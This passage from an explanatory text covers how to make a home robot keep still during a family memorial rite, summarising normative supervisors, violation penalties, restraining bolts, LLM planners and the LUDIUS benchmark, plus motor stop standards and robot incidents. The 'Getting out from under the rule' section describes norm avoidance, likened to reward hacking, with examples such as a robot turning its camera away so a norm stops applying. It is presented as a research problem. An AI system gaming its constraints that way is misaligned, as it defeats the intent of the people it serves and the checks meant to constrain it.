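Recognizing the end of the rite is a separate problem, and the most obvious method, judging each camera image on its own, works poorly. Even if the robot wrongly saw no rite in only one image out of a thousand, it would decide it was free to move about six times in the 6,000 decisions of a ten-minute rite. These errors might cluster, for example when a guest leans in front of the candles, but the family would notice either way.

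A supervisor with a "rite under way" state avoids this, as long as it leaves that state only when it has positive evidence that the rite is over. The same decision threshold still applies, so if it is 0.1, the robot should stay put until it is at least 90% sure the rite has ended.

A timer alone will rarely make it that sure. Suppose that after ten minutes there is a 50% chance that the prayers are still going on. Then everyone stands up. People stand at the end of 90% of rites, but they might also stand for a particular prayer, with a probability of, say, 20%. The probability that the rite is continuing is now:

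(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

This is still above 0.1, so the robot should wait. If people then begin to chat, which they might do with a probability of 80% after a rite and 5% during one, the figure falls to about 1%, and the robot can fetch the cup. The best evidence would be the mother saying that they have finished.

If the robot does get up too early and the aunt raises her hand to stop it, it should learn from that too, by treating her gesture as evidence that the rite is still going on. Tan and colleagues' robot makes this kind of inference. When it has a rule against throwing away other people's belongings and somebody stops it from throwing something away, it raises its estimate that the object belongs to someone.

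The robot might miss the end of the rite, so it also needs a way to check. The family might leave for the garden one by one, without standing up together or saying that the rite is over. A robot that relied on a clear signal could still be waiting by the wall the next morning. After the room has been empty for a while, the robot could send a silent message to the mother's phone asking whether it may move.

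## Making the robot obey

Even if the robot knows the family's rule and detects that the rite is under way, it may still reach for the cup if its controller treats the rule as just another piece of information. An engineer can remove the forbidden actions from the robot's options, penalize violations during training, rank the rule above the errand, or state the rule to a language model and rely on it to comply. These methods differ most in what happens when the robot has a stronger incentive to complete the errand.

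### Taking the action off the list

An action filter removes forbidden actions before the robot chooses. Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced one for norms in 2021, the *normative supervisor*, and Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes how it works. At every step:

1. A labelling function turns the current state into facts, such as "there is a rite in the living room" and "the robot is in the living room".
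2. The supervisor combines the facts with the norms, including the counts-as rules, in defeasible deontic logic. It adds a constraint that the robot can take only one action at a time.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor deletes those actions, and the robot takes whichever remaining action it values most.

If the robot's options are driving to the cup, turning its head and holding, the counts-as rules classify the first two as moving. The prover then derives that both are forbidden, which leaves only holding.

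If the engineer writes the mother's instruction as an obligation for the robot to hold its posture, rather than a ban on moving, the constraint in the second step forbids every other action, including ones that nobody thought to list. But the constraint assumes that the robot can do only one action at a time. If the robot can hold its posture and whisper an answer at the same time, the engineer needs to describe its options in more detail, or the supervisor will also stop it from whispering.

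Sometimes every action open to the robot breaks a norm. Suppose the rite begins while the robot is in the doorway, and the family also has a rule against blocking doorways. The robot then breaks a rule whether it holds or drives away. For such cases the supervisor has a "lesser evil" module, which scores each action by how much of the normative system it violates and recommends only the actions that violate it least. If the family also forbids noise, the module would reject driving away with the reversing beeper on, since that breaks two rules. That would still leave a choice between holding and leaving quietly, which each break one.

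### What the filter costs

Neufeld tested the supervisor on a miniature version of Pac-Man with a grid of 5 by 3 squares, eleven food pellets and one ghost. Winning earns 500 points. After Pac-Man eats a special pellet, the ghost turns blue, and eating it earns another 200 points. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under two counts-as rules, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent. Agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. Some learned from the game's points alone, and others also received a penalty for each violation.

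| Training | Filter during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Points and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Points and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped the agent from eating ghosts but made it play badly. The agent had learned its strategy when it could still eat ghosts, and the filter only blocked moves as they came up. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns a road is private only when it reaches the gate and has to turn back. Likewise, a home robot that plans its afternoon without knowing about the rite might be in the middle of the half circle when the rule takes effect. When penalties were added during training, the agent learned to plan around the norm, and the filter then prevented nearly all the remaining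 violations.

Pac-Man still ate one ghost in 1,000 games. The ghost collided with Pac-Man just as he ate the special pellet. It was not yet edible when he chose the move, so the filter did not block the move.

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced *shielding* in 2018 to keep learning agents out of unsafe states. The engineer supplies a temporal formula and a simplified model of the environment, and software uses them to work out in advance which states leave the agent no way to avoid a violation. The shield blocks any action that could lead to one of those states. If the rules forbid both moving during a rite and blocking a doorway, a shield would keep the robot out of the doorway when a rite is due, because once the rite began the robot would break a rule by staying or by leaving.

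If the only rule is the ban on moving, however, looking ahead adds nothing. The robot can always comply by holding still, so the shield would block the same actions as the supervisor. The shield also needs a model of when rites can begin, which the normative supervisor does not. If the model allows for a rite at any moment, a strict shield would ban the robot from doorways all day. Neufeld also argues that temporal logic suits straightforward safety constraints better than norms, because engineers can easily make mistakes when translating exceptions and counts-as rules into temporal formulas by hand.

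### How large a penalty is large enough

A violation penalty leaves the forbidden action available but makes it less attractive. Whether the penalty is enough to deter the robot depends on the numbers. Suppose that each step lasts one second, fetching the cup takes 20 steps and earns 10 points, and the rite lasts 600 steps. The robot loses *p* points for every step in which it moves during the rite. Like most learning agents, it discounts future rewards, here by a factor of 0.999 per step, so 10 points a minute from now are worth about 9.4 now.

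If the robot sets off as soon as the rite begins, it collects the discounted reward and pays 20 discounted penalties:

10 × 0.999²⁰ − *p* × (1 + 0.999 + … + 0.999¹⁹) ≈ 9.80 − 19.81*p*

If it waits until the rite is over, it pays no penalty but gets the reward 600 steps later:

10 × 0.999⁶²⁰ ≈ 5.38

The robot scores higher by going at once than by waiting when 9.80 − 19.81*p* is more than 5.38, or when *p* is below about 0.22. It therefore disturbs the rite if the penalty is 0.2 points per step, but waits if it is 0.25.

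Doubling the reward doubles the threshold, to about 0.45. A penalty of 1 point per step is more than enough to stop the robot from crossing the room for a single cup, but the robot would still cross it for a tray of glasses worth 45 points.

The threshold also depends on things unrelated to the family. Without discounting, waiting would not reduce the robot's total reward, so any penalty above zero would be enough to make it wait. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.999, later rewards count for less, and the threshold for one cup rises to 0.45. If an aunt is going to clear the table as soon as the rite ends, the robot gets no reward for waiting, and the threshold is 0.49.

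A filter has no threshold of this kind. In the notation used earlier, it makes the robot choose

the best *a* in *A*(*s*) − *B*(*c*)

Driving to the cup is not in that set, so the robot never compares its value with anything, whether the cup is worth 10 points or 10 million. The drawbacks are that the prover must run at every step, an agent that did not train with the rule plays clumsily under it, and the method depends completely on the labels. If the software fails to label the scene as a rite, *B* is empty and the robot drives to the cup.

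### Restraining bolts

In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed a *restraining bolt* for learning agents, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It gives the agent extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a temporal logic formula. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) showed that this works badly for norms that apply only in certain conditions. A rule such as "if there is a rite, hold" is also satisfied when there is no rite, so the agent earns the extra reward then too, which gives it a reason to prolong the episode.

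One example is a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore, sells them at a market and may run into bandits on the way. If the merchant earns a bonus *r* for every step in which it does not cut wood illegally, *r* has to be more than 103.1 to outweigh the value of the wood. But if *r* is more than 60.0, the merchant does better by staying among the bandits and collecting bonuses than by finishing its journey, so no value of *r* gets it to finish the journey without cutting wood illegally.

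Neufeld and colleagues therefore designed a *normative restraining bolt*, which instead describes the violation and attaches a negative reward to it. For the memorial, the violation is moving after a rite has started and before it has ended. Software converts this description into a small state machine and adds the machine's state to the robot's own, which gives the policy the context it needs. When no rite is under way, the robot receives no reward or penalty from the bolt.

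Two features suit the sit-still rule. First, a violation can depend on the robot's action and not only on the resulting state, which most methods based on temporal logic do not allow. Second, the state machine steps back after each violation, so the robot is penalized for every further second of movement until it holds still. The temporal formula discussed earlier did not distinguish one violation from several.

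The merchant learned each set of norms in 5,000 practice runs. A 100-point penalty stopped it from cutting wood. When an exception added 100 points if it was carrying no wood, this cancelled the penalty for the first tree, and the merchant cut exactly one. A 50-point penalty made it take a shorter, less profitable route to reach the market before sunset. The researchers found these numbers by trial and error.

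### Calculating the penalties

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) replaces the guesswork in setting penalties with an algorithm. MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each goal. Here each norm is a separate goal, and the engineer only has to rank the norms. The software finds the policies that would be best under some combination of penalties, picks the one that respects the ranking, and calculates the smallest penalties that make it the best choice. The researchers prove that the resulting policy minimises violations in order of rank.

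In one test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas. The only road to the market went through a dangerous area. When the merchant had only the second norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, ranked in that order, it crossed the dangerous area on the road but avoided another one, even though that one led to more goods.

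The calculated penalties were 15.5 points for missing the sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, although avoiding danger was the less important norm. A penalty has to exceed what the merchant would gain by breaking the norm, so its size doesn't depend on the norm's importance. In another test, where the game forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, 2.9 points were enough to enforce the same danger norm. A penalty that works in one household may therefore fail in another where the robot would gain more by breaking the norm.

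Keeping a separate estimate for each norm also lets the software suspend one. When the mother says the robot may move, the software can set that norm's weight to zero without retraining the robot, though it may have to recalculate the other penalties. In the merchant's world, a permission to cut wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second and obeyed the ban from then on.

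The guarantee is slightly limited because it covers the *discounted* number of violations, which gives later ones less weight. At a discount factor of 0.999 per second, a movement at the end of a ten-minute rite counts only about 55% as much as one at the beginning, and the family would probably disagree with that weighting. The calculation is also slow and memory-intensive. For the two norms in the sunset test, it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory on a very simple map.

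### Penalties in a larger world

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler combined restraining bolts with neural networks, which can handle far more states than a table of values can. Calculating exact penalties was no longer feasible, so they searched for good ones by training agents with 100 different settings for each set of norms. They tested the method in a larger Pac-Man maze with 55 pellets and two ghosts, and averaged each final result over 20 separately trained agents that each played 10,000 games.

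Without norms, agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With a norm against eating ghosts, they ate 0.009 or 0.005 per game, depending on the learning algorithm. The search settled on a penalty of 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth. Larger penalties reduced both violations and scores up to a point, after which neither changed much.

With one of the algorithms, the average score fell from 1,490 to 869. That drop of 621 points is smaller than the 740 or so points a game that the agent had earned from the ghosts it no longer ate. It also won 93% of its games, up from 84%. The agent had evidently learned to play well within the rule, unlike the filtered agent in the miniature maze.

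Penalties were much less dependable when norms conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues added a higher-ranking norm that Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. Trained with one learning algorithm, Pac-Man broke this norm in 3.6% of games. Trained with another and the same penalties, it broke the norm in 40.6% of games and won only 18%. Engineers would have to retest the penalties whenever they changed the robot's learning algorithm.

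Earlier agents with a normative supervisor had averaged 0.02 to 0.04 violations per game in a similar maze. So good training can produce fewer violations than a filter, although the comparison is loose because the mazes and learning methods differed. All the agents in the 2026 experiments also received correct labels from the game, such as which ghost was blue. The researchers note that wrong labels would cause undeserved and missed punishments. In a home robot, software is likely to get labels such as "there is a rite" wrong.

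### Putting the rule first

Another way to avoid deciding how large the penalties should be is to rank the goals and never trade one against the other. Neufeld's 2022 paper includes a method that does this. For each action, the agent estimates the penalties it can expect from then on and the reward for its task. It keeps only the actions with the lowest expected penalties and chooses among those by task reward.

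In the cup example with a penalty of 1 point per step, going at once scores −19.81 on the norm and 9.80 on the task, while waiting scores 0 and 5.38. The robot rejects going at once because −19.81 is lower than 0, without considering the task scores. If the penalty were a hundredth of a point, going at once would score about −0.2 on the norm, and the robot would still reject it. Neufeld proves this in general: a policy that best satisfies the norms under one penalty does so under every other. This is close to what Raz meant by an exclusionary reason, since the number of cups cannot influence the decision. Unlike the filter, the ranking also counts violations that an action would lead to later.

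In the miniature Pac-Man game, ranking and weighted penalties led to the same policy, which ate 0.142 ghosts per game without the filter. The filter prevented nearly all of those violations, so the agent could have avoided them. Ranking removes the threshold, but the agent still relies on learned estimates, which are sometimes wrong.

Another well-known and absurd result of a strict ranking is that the robot may never act at all. Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so the car never leaves. Likewise, a home robot whose top norm is to keep still during rites might stay on its charger every day, because someone could start a rite while it was crossing the living room.

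One remedy is to ignore small differences. In Neufeld's method the norm has a threshold of zero, so any expected violation counts. With a threshold of −0.01, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a point would count as full compliance, and the robot could leave its charger. The trip during the rite, at −19.81, would still be forbidden.

The 2026 paper relaxes the ranking at a different point, when the engineers compare trained agents and decide which penalties to keep. They weight each norm's compliance rate by *b* to the power of its rank. With *b* = 10, a gain of ten percentage points on one norm offsets a loss of one point on the norm ranked just above it. When the researchers raised *b* to come closer to a strict ranking, agents complied only slightly better with the top norm and much worse with the one below it.

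*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines ranked goals with a more elaborate way of deciding whether a norm applies. In Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, advisors for different stakeholders argue for and against applying a norm. In the living room, the mother's advisor might argue that a rite is under way, and the manufacturer's that the battery is nearly empty and the robot has to dock. A symbolic reasoning engine decides which arguments stand, and the learning agent trains on its decisions. People can read the arguments afterwards, which they cannot do with a learned estimate. Alcaraz tests two forms of ranked selection, lexicographic and δ-lexicographic, on simulated taxis.

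### Getting out from under the rule

While developing π-NoCCHIO, Alcaraz identified a problem he calls *norm avoidance*, in which an agent gets around a norm without breaking it. The agent brings about a situation where the norm no longer applies, then takes the action the norm would otherwise have forbidden. Alcaraz compares this to reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward in a way the designer never intended.

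The robot could get around the sit-still rule without ever moving while the rule applies. The rule applies only when there is a rite and the robot is in the living room. A robot that sees the family arranging chairs could go into the kitchen and stay busy there. It could turn its camera to the wall so that its software stopped labelling the scene as a rite. If speaking is allowed, it could ask, "Shall I put the television on?" and treat the resulting disruption as the end of the prayers.

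None of the methods described so far prevents this by itself. A filter deletes only the actions that the norms forbid at that moment, and penalties and rankings count only violations, so none of them catches a robot that escapes a norm without breaking it. The merchant, for example, may cut a tree when it is carrying no wood, so it could drop its wood before each new tree and never break the rule. The game happens to discourage this by deducting points for unloading anywhere except at the market.

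The robot may, however, have gone into the kitchen because the dishwasher had finished, rather than as a trick. Alcaraz proposes several remedies and compares them in settings that vary in whether the agent or something else made the norm lapse, whether the agent could have reached its goal while complying fully, and whether a second goal would have taken it through the same situation anyway.

For the memorial, an engineer could apply the first of these distinctions by recording who caused each change of context. The rule would lapse if the family stood up and started chatting, but the supervisor would keep it in force if the label "rite" disappeared because the robot turned its camera away. This would not cover a robot that leaves early for the kitchen, because the rule never started to apply in that case. To cover it, the mother would have to say what she wanted, which may have been only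 that the robot should keep out of the way.

### Telling the planner the rule

A language model that plans for a robot has usually been trained already, so the engineer may be unable to add penalties. The simplest alternative is to put the rule in the model's instructions. Planners in *NormAct* often broke rules even when they were stated, but a newer test had more favourable results.

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated home in which a vision-language model controls a robot through commands such as *moveto*, *pickup*, *say* and *stop*. The robot sees a panoramic image, hears the residents and can look up what happened earlier in the week. Of the 750 scored episodes, 100 follow a Korean family celebrating Seollal, the Lunar New Year. The model's instructions include the family's customs as household rules, such as serving food to elders before children.

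On these 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 each passed 87, GPT-6 Astra 85, Claude Opus 5.5 82, Gemini 4 Argon 78 and GPT-5.6 Sol 77. The best model with openly available weights, Kimi K3, passed 72. The much older GPT-4o passed 37.

The robot can fail without breaking a rule. It must also complete its task to pass, and it can fail by trying to pick up something out of reach. Another language model read the transcripts and separately scored whether the robot was at least attempting the right thing. Grok 4.7 was doing so in 92 of 100 episodes and Fable 5.2 in 91, so these leading models misjudged the situation in eight and nine episodes respectively, even though they had been given the rules. The results also come from only one family with one set of customs.

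Kim and colleagues also checked whether the models were following the family's rules or their own knowledge of Korean etiquette. They reversed the rules in 11 episodes so that, for instance, children came before elders, or the robot had to hand an elder something with one hand instead of two. Across seven models, 57 pairings of a model and an episode had passed under the original rules, and 56 of them also passed under the reversed rules. In the exception, Gemini repeatedly searched its memory until it ran out of model calls, a failure that had little to do with etiquette.

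This is encouraging for teaching robots conventions, since a planner that can serve the children first because the family says so can probably also learn that this family mourns by walking in procession. The check includes only combinations that had already passed once, so it shows that obedience carries over to an unfamiliar rule but doesn't measure how often models obey.

A stated rule has no penalty threshold that anyone can calculate, so nobody can predict how many cups it would take before the model inferred that the mother would allow an exception. An engineer can reduce this risk by combining the sentence with a filter. In LUDIUS, the software around the model already refuses impossible commands and gives a reason, such as that both hands are full. It could also refuse *moveto* during a rite, with the message "The family is holding a rite. Wait until it ends." With that explanation,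 the planner would not mistake the blocked command for a mechanical fault and keep retrying it.

### Scoring a robot that should do nothing

LUDIUS scores many episodes with automatic checks. Some apply only to the final state, while others pass if a condition was true at any point. A *maintain* check requires the condition to be true in every state the software observes, so if an object has to stay where it is, the robot fails as soon as it moves the object, even if it puts it back. In one episode, Margaret asks the robot to leave her open notebook alone, and then her husband Arthur asks the robot to bring it to him. The notebook has to stay in place throughout, and the robot has to explain why and suggest an alternative, such as Arthur reading it where it is.

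For the sit-still rule, counting commands is better than a maintain check on the robot's position. The maintain check would catch the ten-second trip to the cup, which a check of the final state would miss, but it would also fail a robot that a toddler had pushed aside and pass one that waved its arms while staying in place. LUDIUS can already count events after a given moment, so the test could require zero commands to drive, turn, gesture or pick something up during the rite.

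The harder problem is that LUDIUS normally treats inaction as a failure when it tests compliance with norms. The robot has to reach its goal in a way that respects the rule, and a robot that refuses or does nothing fails. If a resident wants the news at 11 p.m. and the house rule forbids using the speakers, for example, the robot has to turn on the television with captions and no sound. This is a sensible way to stop models from scoring well by being useless. At the memorial, though, doing nothing is the correct behaviour, and the robot that holds still should pass. (LUDIUS does reward staying out of things elsewhere, such as when two residents pause briefly in a conversation.)

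Reversing the criterion would not work either, because a robot that did nothing would pass. So would a model that fails to issue commands, a common fault of GPT-4o and some of the smaller models in LUDIUS. The test therefore needs a second episode with the same room, seating and cup, in which the family is watching television and the robot has to fetch the cup. The robot should count as obeying the rule only if it passes both episodes. The first episode should also continue after the rite, to test whether the robot remembers the cup once it is free to move.

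A ten-minute test of keeping still would also be longer than most LUDIUS episodes, which last two to four simulated minutes. The clock advances only while the software waits for the next event, so the model's thinking takes no simulated time. During ten quiet minutes, the model might have to decide whether to move only when the cup appeared, a phone rang or somebody coughed. Passing would show that the planner chose not to move on those few occasions, but not that a real robot, with motors that have to hold its weight and reflexes that bypass the planner, had kept still for all 600 seconds.

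## What sitting still requires of the machine

When the planner chooses *wait*, the motors may still have to hold the robot's limbs up against gravity. If the robot is holding out a 2-kilogram arm whose centre of mass is 30 centimetres from the shoulder, gravity exerts a torque of 2 × 9.81 × 0.3 ≈ 5.9 newton metres on the joint. Unless the joint has a brake or very stiff gears, the motor has to supply an equal and opposite torque for the whole ten minutes. The motor gets warm, and a fan may come on during a prayer. Lowering the arm before the rite avoids nearly all of this.

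The family's robot has a wide wheeled base, so it stays upright without power. A robot on two legs, or on two wheels side by side, behaves more like a pole standing on its end. If it starts with a small lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean after *t* seconds is roughly

θ(*t*) = θ₀ · cosh(*t* · √(*g*/*h*))

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. With *h* at 0.9 metres, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 3 degrees in half a second and 14 degrees in a second. (A robot whose knees also lost power would fold up sooner.) To stay up, the controller has to keep measuring the lean and driving the ankles or wheels against it, so the robot sways slightly even when everything works. Switching it off would cause the largest movement of the afternoon.

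### How still is still enough?

No powered robot is perfectly still, so the engineer needs a tolerance, a limit on how much the robot may move during the hold action. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any standard.

| Part of the robot | Limit during the rite |
|---|---|
| Base speed | 1 centimetre per second |
| Base drift | 2 centimetres from where the hold began |
| Joint speed | 1 degree per second |
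| Joint drift | 2 degrees from the resting posture |
| Head turns | None |
| Idle animations, such as simulated breathing | Off |
| Lights | One dim, steady light |
| Fans | Allowed, at the lowest speed that cools the motors |
| Speech | None, except to raise an alarm |

The limits on speed and drift catch different faults. A base creeping at 1 millimetre per second would pass the speed check but end the rite 60 centimetres from its place. If the base shook 1 centimetre to each side twice a second, it would pass the drift check, but its speed would peak at about 13 centimetres per second and everyone would notice. For an arm 60 centimetres long, a shoulder turning at 1 degree per second moves the hand at about 1 centimetre per second, so the joint limits match the base limits.

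A balancing robot might fail this test even when it is standing as still as it can. If its body sways 1 centimetre to each side every three seconds, its speed peaks at about 2 centimetres per second, twice the limit. The engineer could relax the limit, but it would be simpler to have the robot sit, as the mother said, on something that supports its weight.

The lower half of the table is a set of counts-as rules, which a family could reasonably change. Fans are allowed because overheated motors would end the hold. The light lets a guest see that the robot is on, and it is steady because a blinking one would attract attention in a candlelit room.

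The controller also needs a starting point from which to measure drift, and it should reset that point if somebody moves the robot. Otherwise the robot would drive back to its old place after the toddler pushes it.

### What a stop function guarantees

Machine builders have long had to define stopping precisely, because people put their hands into stopped machines. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. IEC 61800-5-2, a standard for motor drives, defines corresponding safety functions.

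| Stop category | Function in the drive | What happens | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe torque off | The drive cuts power to the motor at once | The motor produces no torque |
| 1 | Safe stop 1 | The motor brakes under control, then loses power | An orderly stop, then no torque |
| 2 | Safe stop 2, then safe operating stop | The motor brakes under control and keeps its power | The drive holds the position and reacts if it leaves a set range |

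Gravity can still turn a motor that produces no torque. After a category 0 stop, the family's robot would stay by the wall, but a raised arm might sink into somebody's lap, and a two-legged robot would fall over. Category 1 has the same drawback once the power goes off, although the robot could first use the controlled phase to lower its arm or sit down. Category 1 might be good enough for a robot that is already sitting with its arms at rest, and it would be quieter.

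A category 2 stop usually suits a social hold best, because the robot comes to rest smoothly, keeps its posture and can get up afterwards without restarting. During the *safe operating stop* that follows, the drive compares the motor's position with where it stopped and supplies power to resist outside forces.

An engineer should copy the idea with some changes. If the motor leaves its permitted range, the drive usually cuts the power, which is sensible for a lathe but would make a balancing robot fall after a slight wobble. The social tolerance should therefore be well inside the safety limit. At 2 centimetres of drift, the controller could gently correct the position and log the breach, and only a much larger deviation would trigger the safety reaction. Resisting outside forces also makes less sense at home, where a toddler may be pushing the robot.

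A social hold cannot replace the emergency stop, because IEC 60204-1 requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off. Even a certified standstill function, like a supervisor, needs a signal that the rite has started.

### The standards for home robots and balancing robots

ISO 13482 is the safety standard closest to the family's robot. Its 2014 edition covers "personal care robots". A revision with a broader title, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is meant to replace it. The revision reached the final approval stage on 24 July 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, and ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026. The summary describes requirements for hazards and physical contact between people and robots, but none for social behaviour.

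ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In February 2026, ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* reported a target publication date of around May 2028, given by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3. In September, TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported that the draft was still under committee review and that 89 member countries would then vote on it.

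The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For household robots, it points to other standards, such as ISO 13482. Even after publication, then, the standard written specifically for machines that can fall over would not cover a two-legged robot in a family's home.

Designers of industrial robots already treat staying still as something a robot does with its power on. In September 2026, Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid that weighs 129 kilograms. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that when people come close, the robot can move around them, stop or sit down, and that a separate safety controller triggers these responses. The company's technology chief told TecnoAndroid that it wanted to move beyond robots that shut off abruptly and then need restarting. These are the maker's claims about a product that customers cannot use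 before 2027, but the reasoning is sound, since a robot this heavy could hurt someone nearby if it lost power and collapsed.

Research has a similar emphasis on physical hazards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which concentrated on physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards or social and ethical questions. An ethics standard for humanoids proposed by China's industry ministry comes closer to the mother's problem. It would let users turn off a robot's "emotional mode" with one touch, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. That would change the robot's social behaviour without cutting its power, though it might not stop the robot from fetching cups.

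### What a motionless robot conveys

A robot can stay within every limit in the table and still bother the family, because people read meaning into stillness. Puppeteers have thought about this more than most engineers have. Lewis, Collins and colleagues (2026) drew thirteen principles from puppetry books for *Invisible Strings*, then had three professional puppeteers combine and cut them to eight.

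One of the eight is to use movement and stillness carefully. Puppets that are supposed to be alive make small movements almost constantly, so when one stops, the audience looks at it and waits for something to happen. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a robot could use idle motion to show that it is available and move less to show that it is concentrating. They also suggest keeping other robots still while one is talking, so they don't draw attention from the speaker. The family wants much the same from its robot during the prayers.

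But if the robot normally sways and "breathes" and then stops suddenly at the first prayer, some guests may look at it and wonder what is coming. The controller could avoid this by fading out the idle motion while people are still finding their seats. A robot at a memorial would do better to go unnoticed, even if that means switching off the breathing entirely. Puppeteers might object, since another of the principles is that a puppet or robot that is alive is always breathing, but their aim is to keep a character alive for an audience.

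Lewis and colleagues point out that an observer might take a robot's joint calibration for a shrug of apathy. During a eulogy, that would be worse than the robot going to the kitchen. Calibration may also start without the task planner, so the hold has to postpone it explicitly.

The resting posture matters too, because the robot will keep it for ten minutes. A camera head pointed at one guest would look like a stare. Lewis and colleagues warn that a robot gazing blankly ahead may seem uninterested, and they advise designers to choose what it looks at. Since the tolerance doesn't allow head turns, the robot has to choose where to look before the hold begins. It could face the person leading the prayers, or lower its head.

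These principles are craft knowledge, and Lewis and colleagues did not test them by showing people a robot. They say they know of no earlier work that deliberately explored stillness as a way of conveying focus. The principles are a good reason to try a posture out on the family beforehand, but they don't show that the family will read it as intended.

### From the microphone to the motors

Suppose the robot misses the start of the rite and rolls towards the cup, and the aunt says "Stop!" Her word has to pass through several stages, and it can get lost at each of them:

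1. The microphone picks up the sound. The robot's own fan and wheels are closer to it than the aunt is, and people at memorials tend to whisper.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into words. It can fail on a quiet voice, an accent or two people talking at once.
3. Dialogue software works out which command the words express. "Stop" might mean the wheels, the whole errand or only the robot's last remark.
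4. The controller cancels what is running. It may cancel the errand but leave the idle animation going, because a different program runs it.
5. The motion planner and motors bring the robot to rest. If the planner has already queued the next two seconds of movement, the robot may finish them first.

Even when every stage works, the delays add up. Suppose the software needs 0.5 seconds to decide that the aunt has finished speaking, 0.4 seconds to transcribe the word and 1 second for a language model to choose the command. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot travels 38 centimetres during those 1.9 seconds. Braking at 0.5 metres per second squared adds another 4 centimetres. A button on the robot's body that directly triggered a controlled stop would save almost all of the 38 centimetres. A small program that listened only for "stop" would save some of it and require less interpretation. Neither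 would need to check who may give or lift the order, since letting anybody halt a slow wheeled robot is usually harmless.

The middle stages can go badly, as one recorded conversation shows. In *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) studied visitors who met Pepper, a humanoid robot that could hold conversations, at a Paris science museum in July 2022. A visitor they call Tom asked Pepper for a joke, but it kept dancing and said nothing. To explain this, one person behind Tom said that it hadn't finished its dance, and another said that he was disturbing it. Pepper then told Tom that if he wanted it to stop dancing, he only had to say "stop dancing". Tom said it, and after 1.7 seconds Pepper replied that it couldn't stop because it was not dancing.

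The microphone and speech recognition evidently worked, since the answer was about dancing, so the failure came at a later stage. A plausible guess is that the dialogue software checked whether a dance program was running, found none, and had no access to what the arms were doing. Rudaz and Licoppe do not explain the software's reply or record whether Pepper kept moving after the order to stop. The caption describing it as still dancing refers to the earlier request for a joke.

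Nobody was in danger, so this was purely a social failure, and the visitors repaired it themselves. They laughed, and one said the robot was "trolling" Tom. Rudaz and Licoppe found that bystanders often described the robot's odd behaviour in a way that made it seem competent. A manufacturer that counted complaints would therefore miss many failures. Mourners might be less willing to treat a robot's mistake as a joke.

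In another exchange in the study, a girl laughed and jumped towards Pepper, and it said "pardon?", as it was programmed to do whenever it heard a sound but could not make out any words. She protested that she hadn't said anything. This exchange is more worrying for the memorial, because a robot with the same programming would say "pardon?" to somebody sobbing. The hold therefore has to switch off the robot's requests for clarification as well as its planned speech, but leave the microphone on so it can still hear the aunt.

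### The restaurant robot in Cupertino

In March 2026, a video spread of a humanoid robot dancing at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. According to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, the robot waved its arms and kicked its legs, then slapped a table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tried to pull it away, and two more came to help. It kept marching in place while they held it, then froze mid-move when staff deactivated it. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) dates the event to a few weeks before 18 March and reports that the first employee was trying to reach the robot's control app while holding on to the robot. All three employees had to duck under its arms. An employee said the only damage was a few spilled sauces.

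A restaurant employee said that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space", according to The Daily Beast's *restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos*. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", as quoted in eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*. The company added that a guest had asked for the robot to be closer to the table than usual. The accounts are compatible, since the employee's explains the choice of dance and the company's explains the lack of space. Both come from the restaurant's side, and no independent investigation has confirmed either.

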